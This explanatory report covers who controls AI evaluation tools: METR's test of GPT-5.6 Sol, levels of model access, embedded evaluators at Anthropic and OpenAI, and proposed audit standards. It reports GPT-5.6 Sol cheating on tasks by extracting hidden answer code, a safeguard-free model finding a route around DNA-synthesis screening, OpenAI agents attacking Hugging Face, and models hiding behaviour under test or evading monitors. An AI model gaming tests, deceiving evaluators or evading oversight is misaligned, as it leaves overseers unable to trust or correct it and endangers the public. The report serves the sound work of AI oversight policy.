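# Who controls the evaluation tools used to audit AI systems, and how outside researchers gain access

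## What an outside evaluation needs and who supplies it

Before companies release large AI models, they test what the models can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Governments and the public look to outside evaluators, who are people or organisations that test an AI system but are not part of the company that built it, for a second opinion on what the company reports about itself. An outside evaluator can rarely run a serious test alone. The company keeps an unreleased model on its own machines, so the evaluator needs the company's permission, as well as test tasks, software, computing power and money. Whoever supplies these things gains some say over the test.

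### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, to a limited group of trusted organisations. The same day METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, published a summary of its evaluation of the model.

OpenAI supplied most of what METR needed for the evaluation. METR's staff used an API, which let their programs send inputs to the model on OpenAI's machines and receive its outputs. They had access to the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards. They could also read the raw chain of thought, the text the model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier exercise.

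METR supplied the test, a suite of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The suite is used to measure a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR considered none of its time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The estimates varied widely depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same agent software, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding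 them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR's own measurement had failed, and the company under test supplied part of what replaced it. This was not improper, and METR was open about it, but a reader of the headline conclusion would easily miss this dependence on OpenAI.

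METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR said both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

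METR and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, both tested the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its filters for hazardous biology questions, gave SecureBio several checkpoints and offered advice on getting the best performance out of them. SecureBio kept control of its methods. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused. The railfree version, which has neither the external filters nor the learned habit of refusing, set a new high score and reliably found a known though inconvenient way around one commercial screening system. SecureBio could not have discovered this ability by testing only the launch version.

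### Evaluation, audit and depth of access

Both organisations carried out an evaluation, meaning an empirical test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An audit is broader, assessing a system or a company against stated criteria and ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the leading AI companies verify each company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. They would also examine information security, the company's internal use of its models and how its managers make safety decisions. The best current practice reaches only the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance.

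People confuse the two words often enough that METR issued a correction. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight.

How far an evaluator can see into a model is a separate matter. The usual vocabulary comes from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adapts it to AI:

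- With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs to a model and study its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens everything, including the weights (the numbers that training sets and that fix what the model does) and the activations (the values that the model computes as it handles an input). The evaluator can also train the model further.

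A fourth term in the same paper, "outside-the-box" access, refers to information about how a company developed and deployed the system. OpenAI's questionnaire answers were information of this kind.

By these definitions, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was a black-box test, even though METR had a version of the model that no customer gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class both chains of thought and versions without refusals as black-box access, because neither lets the evaluator examine the model's internals. "Deep access" is therefore a loose phrase, and it helps to ask exactly what a company has provided and for how long. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension, and note that two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

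### Who controls the parts

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation infrastructure" to mean everything an evaluation depends on: model access, test data, software, computing power, and the funding and agreements that keep the rest available. The table shows who usually controls each part and who supplied it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Part | Who usually controls it | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
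|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, unless it has published the weights | OpenAI, through its API |
| Information about the model | The developer | OpenAI's questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and incident reports |
| Test data and tasks | Whoever wrote them: evaluators, universities, institutes or developers | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite |
| Software for running and scoring tests | Evaluators and developers | METR's agent software, with a Codex guide from OpenAI |
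| Computing power to run the model | The developer, for a model that it keeps on its own machines | OpenAI |
| Money | Philanthropic funders, governments and developers | METR's own funds, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Legal permission | The developer, by contract | OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement and approval of the post |

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, how it is scored and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation uses. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a company's free credits as only partly the evaluator's own. By these definitions, METR had most of the design authority over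 its test and paid its own staff, while OpenAI controlled the model and the computers. An access regime is the set of rules on who may test a model, how deeply, for how long and with what right to publish. The developer mostly writes these rules for an unreleased model.

Evaluators can test a model without the developer's help if its weights are published. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download and run. An evaluator can also test a closed model without the developer's help once it is on sale, and METR sometimes does, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

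### The people and organisations involved

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the developers that matter most here. They own the models and choose most of the early testers. They have also begun to propose what the testing should cover. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow.

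A few specialist organisations, including METR and SecureBio, do much of the early testing. Apollo Research focuses on whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce investigates incidents and builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents.

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have a standing role. Both were originally called AI safety institutes. OpenAI lists the UK institute and Apollo Research among the outside evaluators of GPT-5.6.

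Audit and consulting firms are newer to this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of AI companies, started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI.

Academic researchers write many of the tests and much of the theory, but they seldom get access to a model before its public release. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products.

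Funders support the nonprofit evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Developers also pay some evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

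### From invited testers to evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing of the leading models began by invitation. In late 2022 and early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to outside experts it chose. One of these groups, ARC Evals, published its findings on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023 and became METR that December. The next report METR lists, on GPT-4o, came out in August 2024, seventeen months after those findings.

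Governments were the next to run outside evaluations. The US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. They had tested the model before Anthropic released it in October, covering biology, cyber abilities, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards.

Access widened somewhat during 2025. OpenAI said in response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside evaluators early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. In November, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators.

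In early 2026 outside evaluators began to shift their focus from AI models to the companies that develop them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. In March METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

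In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident made the older kind of testing look inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. METR had touched on the same weakness in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, writing that a model might simply learn to evade the company's monitors and that an evaluator cannot rule that out without deep access to internal systems.

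Anthropic and OpenAI responded within weeks. In September both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and both then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic gave a METR team this access in October. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four embedded evaluators (outside evaluators who work inside the company, with access near or below that of an employee). The four are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was far narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

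In less than four years, outsiders went from trying out a chatbot by invitation to working at desks inside the companies. They see much more than they did, but they are still there only because the companies agreed to have them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take back. Gyges looks right on this narrow point, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR did find holes in Anthropic's monitoring, using access that no law required the company to give. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether this arrangement holds AI companies to account or serves the priorities of those who supply it.

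## The case for evaluators working inside AI companies by agreement

METR, Apollo Research, Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agree that outside evaluators can learn a great deal when a company invites them in. Much of the evidence about a model's dangers is held in training records, logs of internal use and staff knowledge, which an evaluator cannot get through an API. A company can give access to all of this by signing an agreement, whereas legislators may need years to require it and would first have to know what to ask for.

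### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In September 2026 Apollo Research gave three reasons why this is not enough.

Companies use their models internally, often long before releasing them, and some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise in that period. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Apollo's examples are a misaligned model that starts a rogue deployment inside the company and one that corrupts the training of its successor. An evaluator who first gets access to the model a week before launch may be too late to prevent either.

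A company's procedures can also matter as much as the model itself. The same model is more dangerous at a company whose monitors miss some deployments or whose staff dismiss an alarm. Evaluators have to read the company's records and question its staff to find these problems, because prompting the model won't reveal them.

Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that a model that is capable of deception and can tell a test from real use could look harmless in the test and act differently afterwards. A clean result is therefore weakest as evidence for the kind of model that worries evaluators most. Apollo concluded that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, likewise wrote in *Evaluation Awareness* that Apollo,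 METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

These reasons support different remedies. Evaluation awareness is a reason to examine the model more deeply, which an evaluator might do remotely if the company allowed it. Only the point about procedures requires evaluators on site, and it is hard to see how anyone who wants any outside evaluation could rebut it.

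Tests of a finished model can also fail because the evaluator runs out of hard questions. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied on past trends and information from the developer to reach that judgment, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

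Embedded evaluators would have other things to study. METR has published proposals for analysing a developer's internal incidents, for working out whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and for measuring how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Apollo's plan concerns subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

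- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks on the model suggest no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect the reasoning behind it.

An outsider who has only the final model can examine only the claim about tests, and evaluation awareness weakens even that work. Checking the other claims requires access to training data, internal logs and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI working on these same questions.

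### Amodei's pledge and the bank supervisor

The idea became company policy in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and this had helped convince him. So had the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which showed him what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

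Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other leading companies. The evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

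Amodei called this the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and his argument is strongest here. A company that slows down needs some assurance that its competitors have slowed down too. It can hardly send its own engineers to check, but a third party that both sides trust could do so.

He cited bank supervisors as the precedent, and the two roles are similar in some ways. Bank supervisors and evaluators inside AI companies both stay for a long time, see documents that the public never sees, and can ask questions before a problem becomes a scandal.

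Federal law in the United States lets bank examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can do none of these things to Anthropic. Gyges overstates the contrast in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison if they do wrong, since prison is a matter for prosecutors and courts, but the state does back a bank supervisor's authority. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pledged access as permanent, but that depends on Anthropic keeping its word.

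An invited evaluator's main power is to publish, and the company may limit that too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their whole review for METR, whereas a bank can't veto its supervisor's conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They had started under terms that predated the embedding arrangement, and they expected different terms in future.

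An embedded evaluator may serve the public better than a bank examiner in one respect. US rules keep bank examiners' reports confidential, whereas Anthropic has said METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Gyges also objects to METR's small size and social ties. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. The objection about size is fair if the job is to watch everything Anthropic does. It is weaker against a team that picks a few important claims and checks them thoroughly, which is closer to what Apollo has proposed.

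An embedded evaluator might see what a bank supervisor sees, but doesn't have the same power to act on it. Amodei cited bank supervision only as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees, but many readers will have taken the word "supervisors" to mean more than that.

### Checking secrets on the public's behalf

Anthropic says it embeds evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some information would help people misuse its models, and some, such as details of computing power and training, would help its competitors. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can resolve this by examining the sensitive material and reporting only the conclusion.

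METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a worked example. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report with and without redactions, an internal critique by its own staff, and sample data from earlier tests. METR then sent written questions and interviewed key employees. Among other things, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

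METR also checked the redactions and found them justified on balance, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets. It confirmed that the public version marked each one. One redacted item, an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4, mattered to METR's judgement. METR agreed that the estimate should stay secret but recommended a public summary. The final report disclosed that METR had seen the estimate, though readers cannot check it themselves.

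METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways without showing it in Anthropic's tests. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues, and the published version listed three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them in the meantime. METR's questions also helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. Cooperation probably helped here, because people who fear a penalty tend to answer only what they are asked.

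### Why the companies want to set the terms

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, sets out the developers' case for limiting access. It describes practice among the Forum's members, which are leading AI companies, and recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights.

Security is the most serious reason. A thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and every outside organisation that holds sensitive material is another place to steal it from. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. Embedding eases this worry because the weights stay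 inside the company.

A full description of a company's safeguards could help someone get around them, so the Forum wants even the documents given to reviewers to balance completeness against security.

Outside evaluation also takes staff time and computing power, and the Forum considers qualified assessors scarce. OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. It wanted to test how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further, but few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and expertise for such a test. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and had outsiders review its methods and results over several weeks. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

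OpenAI generally offers outsiders the version of a model it plans to release, and gives deeper access when the question requires it. The approval METR needed for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol is also standard, and OpenAI uses it to check both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check is more awkward because an evaluator and a company may disagree about the facts.

These are all good reasons for having limits, but weaker reasons for letting the company under evaluation set them, because a regulator could also require secure rooms and narrow disclosure. The companies' judgement about where outsiders are useful also already looks mistaken in one respect. The Forum advised in August 2025 that open-ended outside tests are most valuable on models that are about to launch or have already launched, so that the findings do not reflect "development artifacts". A year later, by Apollo's account,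 the Hugging Face incident arose during development, so the Forum's advice would have directed evaluators away from it.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for instance to keep test questions from the developer. Embedding may make this harder, since evaluators may have to keep confidential material on the company's equipment. Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

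### What the evaluators say against their own arrangement

The evaluators have been franker about the weaknesses of invited access than many of their critics would expect. METR wrote its correction about auditing to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the companies and would tell the public if anything really concerning were happening. It feared making companies look safer than they were.

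METR acknowledged that in its 2025 review of Anthropic, it had to assume for many claims that the company was answering in good faith. It also said its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. This is a major limitation, because a dishonest company is the one that most needs an outside check. Employee-like access should help, since evaluators who can look things up themselves depend less on prepared answers. How much it helps will depend on whether they can find records nobody has pointed them to.

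Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Better contracts and more staff could fix the lack of access and resources. Influence is harder to secure by agreement, because a company can give evaluators every document they ask for, let them publish, and then carry on as before.

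No published case yet shows whether a company will keep inviting outside evaluators after they report a seriously damaging finding. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in 2025, so its review doesn't indicate what Anthropic would have done if METR had found that the risk was high.

### Voluntary pilots as a first draft of the law

Supporters of embedding reply that somebody has to try these methods before a legislature can require them. METR has said that it evaluates models partly to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluators, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* invited people to help METR support government or other auditors in using procedures it designs. On this view, even a pilot that finds nothing alarming is useful, because it shows which records an evaluator needs, how long the work takes and where confidentiality gets in the way, and a law written without that experience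 might require tests that reveal little.

Amodei also argues that competition can spread voluntary practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claims that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Events since September partly fit this claim, as OpenAI quickly matched the pledge and the White House Accord brought in more companies. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners while agreeing with its other critics that the access fell short. Rivals may copy a voluntary practice but omit the parts they find most burdensome.

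Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Gyges goes further and suspects an attempt to evade real oversight. That charge is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requests to legislators. Amodei's November essay includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before the September pledge, proposed that leading developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

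Gyges makes a better point about the meantime, which is that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Evaluators can work by agreement without the company being free to end the agreement whenever it likes. A fixed term, or a ban on ending the work early because of an unwelcome finding, would be a small burden on an honest company and would answer much of the complaint that METR has to keep the company happy to stay.

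Anthropic's proposed law would also change who chooses the evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Under such rules, Anthropic might not have been free to pick METR.

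## The case for audits under professional rules and legal duties

Accountants who audit a listed company have duties that its managers cannot waive. The law requires the audit, professional standards govern the work, and a regulator can punish accountants who do it badly. METR has no such legal or professional standing when it evaluates models at Anthropic or OpenAI. Supporters of formal AI audits accept that invited evaluators learn useful things, but object that a company can narrow or end the work and that outsiders have no agreed standard for judging its quality.

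### Lessons from older kinds of audit

Raji, Xu and colleagues made this case in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Their examples are quite different from today's leading models, and include software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces or decides who sees a housing advertisement. They compared thirteen audit schemes in the United States, in fields as different as organic food and nursing homes. Ten of the schemes use third-party auditors, and all ten give the auditor access to information that the public cannot see. In six of those ten, the audited business picks and pays its auditor, and the auditor must be accredited.

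Raji and colleagues argue that an external audit may be no different from an internal review if the company chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces few consequences afterwards. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA, which reviewed documents about only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

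The system that Raji and colleagues propose instead has five parts:

- A national incident reporting system would collect complaints about algorithms, so that auditors could go first to the worst problems.
- A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the work. An oversight board would set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them.
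- Vetted auditors would get access to data and systems, through a controlled interface if the company had secrets to protect.
- Auditors would need training and accreditation, which would be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics.
- Every audit would end in a report on a central register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers.

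Some of the evidence for this plan applies directly to embedded evaluators. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Another study found that audits by the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews in advance. METR admitted a similar weakness when it said it had to take many of Anthropic's answers in good faith.

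Keeping the same auditor also has benefits, because the auditor learns how the company works. Studies of mandatory auditor rotation have found mixed results. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the parts may depend on one another. For instance, access may help only if the auditor is also independent.

### What an auditor of an AI company would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* applies these lessons to the developers of the most capable models. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people who now work inside AI companies by invitation also argued for a stricter arrangement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

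They want auditors to judge the company as a whole because an accurate verdict on one part can mislead, a problem they call an abstraction error. An auditor might find that the flagship product has good safeguards and never see an internal version with fewer. The company might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still do harm when it runs as an agent with a long chain of tools. Securing the public API offers little protection if a thief can copy the weights from a badly guarded server.

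Auditors would look at governance and computing hardware as well as models. They would ask who can approve a release and how staff report problems. They would also compare the computing power a company owns with what it says it used, because a gap might reveal an undisclosed training run.

### Four levels of assurance

How much readers can rely on an audit depends on how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors would state this in every report.

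| Level | Duration | Access | Main work | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Private tests, document review, interviews about governance | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, incident records, staff across several teams | Repeating some of the company's own tests, comparing policy with practice, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
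| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Deception that relies on tampered monitoring or collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Checks by several independent teams, hardware verification, rewards for whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that no designer foresaw |

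At AAL-1, after three weeks of API testing, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company had followed its own release procedure. Only AAL-4 auditors try to rule out deliberate deception by a company with money and a strong motive to cheat. The authors took that standard from arms control and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

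They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

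The lowest level, AAL-1, stretches the meaning of "audit". Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but METR says it has never claimed to have audited anything. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions' standards would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. METR's usage seems safer, since an AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and few readers would expect that of an audit.

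A company could grant much of the access for AAL-3 by invitation. But AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay for the audit, that the auditor be able to examine any area of concern, and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. A company can't set up this oversight alone, because the body must be independent of it.

### Rules that protect the auditor's judgement

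Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their independence rules from finance. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms would publish their financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. People moving between an audit firm and an AI company would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

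The auditor, not the company, would choose the methods, measurements and definition of success, and could widen the inquiry if they found something troubling. Companies could correct factual errors at set points in the audit. The auditor would record their objections, and an arbitrator could settle disputes.

When a company refuses to hand over evidence, financial auditors normally qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without a good reason. This would give auditors real power without a new law, but only if readers expect a clean opinion and notice when it is missing.

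Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a nonprofit to enforce AI auditing rules, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit would inspect audits, fine auditors or take away their accreditation, and write standards subject to final government approval.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

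Evaluators have already written down some conditions for their own work. Transluce hosted the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, and the Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. The full title calls it a set of "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Its main conditions, as Adan and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues describe them, are these:

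- **Access.** The evaluator can at least query the model freely, and ideally can examine its internals.
- **Computing power.** The evaluator has enough to explore and to repeat tests.
- **Time.** The schedule allows a thorough assessment.
- **Autonomy.** The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.
- **Money.** Payment does not depend on the findings, and the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
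- **Transparency.** Readers learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company put on access and publication.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluation can meet one of these conditions but may not meet another. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, as the transparency condition requires, but the need for approval is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's control over how it presents results.

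AEF-1 also leaves a lot out. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work. It covers only whether a given evaluation met its conditions, so a company that turns every evaluator away breaks none of them, and an evaluator who has a good experience this year has no claim to access next year. The conditions also don't set how safe a model has to be or require a company to act on what it learns. The Forum recommends them as a baseline for contracts, so they are binding only to the extent that the company and the evaluator write them into one.

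The standard is still useful because it gives evaluators a common list to bring to negotiations and readers a way to compare reports. But its clauses on time and access would matter much more if a company could not get a respectable evaluation without accepting them.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

The White House Accord made this more pressing in September 2026, because developers that signed it promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objected that the accord does not say who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. A customer could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system. Developers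 could also keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of their quality. She thinks that AI specialists and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. She cites a joint product of the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC as a promising step. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

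Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN called for rules on auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The article's summary acknowledges a commercial interest, saying that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't." Desai's article also discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Both firms would gain customers if AI companies had to hire accredited auditors.

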